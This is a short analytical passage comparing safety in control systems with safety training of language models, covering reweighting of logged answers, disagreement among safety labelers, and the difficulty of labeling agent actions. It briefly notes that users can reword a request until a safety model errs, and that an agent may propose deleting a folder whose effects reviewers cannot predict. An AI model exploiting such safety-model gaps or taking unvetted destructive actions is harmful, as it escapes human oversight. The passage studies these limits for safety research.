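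Fresh labels are especially valuable because reweighting old ones rarely works for long texts. Developers who have the old model can calculate the exact probability it gave to each logged answer, but an answer's weight is a product over its tokens, so long answers have the same problem as long runs. Fresh labels avoid this, but developers need new ones whenever they change the model or how they select answers.

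Other differences make language models harder to check. A collision is usually easy to recognize, while the crowdworkers in Safe RLHF often disagreed about what was safe. Users who want a harmful answer can also keep rewording a request until they get one, whereas pedestrians don't look for errors in a robot's cost model. The prompts that reach a deployed system may therefore trigger the safety model's errors far more often than a random test set would.

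The analogy with control becomes close again when a language model holds a long conversation or operates other software, because the next state then depends on a user's reply or on what a command does to a computer. Dai and colleagues studied only single answers, and Wachi and colleagues' theory excludes systems that plan or search using earlier scores. If an agent proposes to delete a folder, a person can read the command but may not know whether another program needs the files. To label the command as safe, the person has to predict its effects, and the log may contain no example of them.
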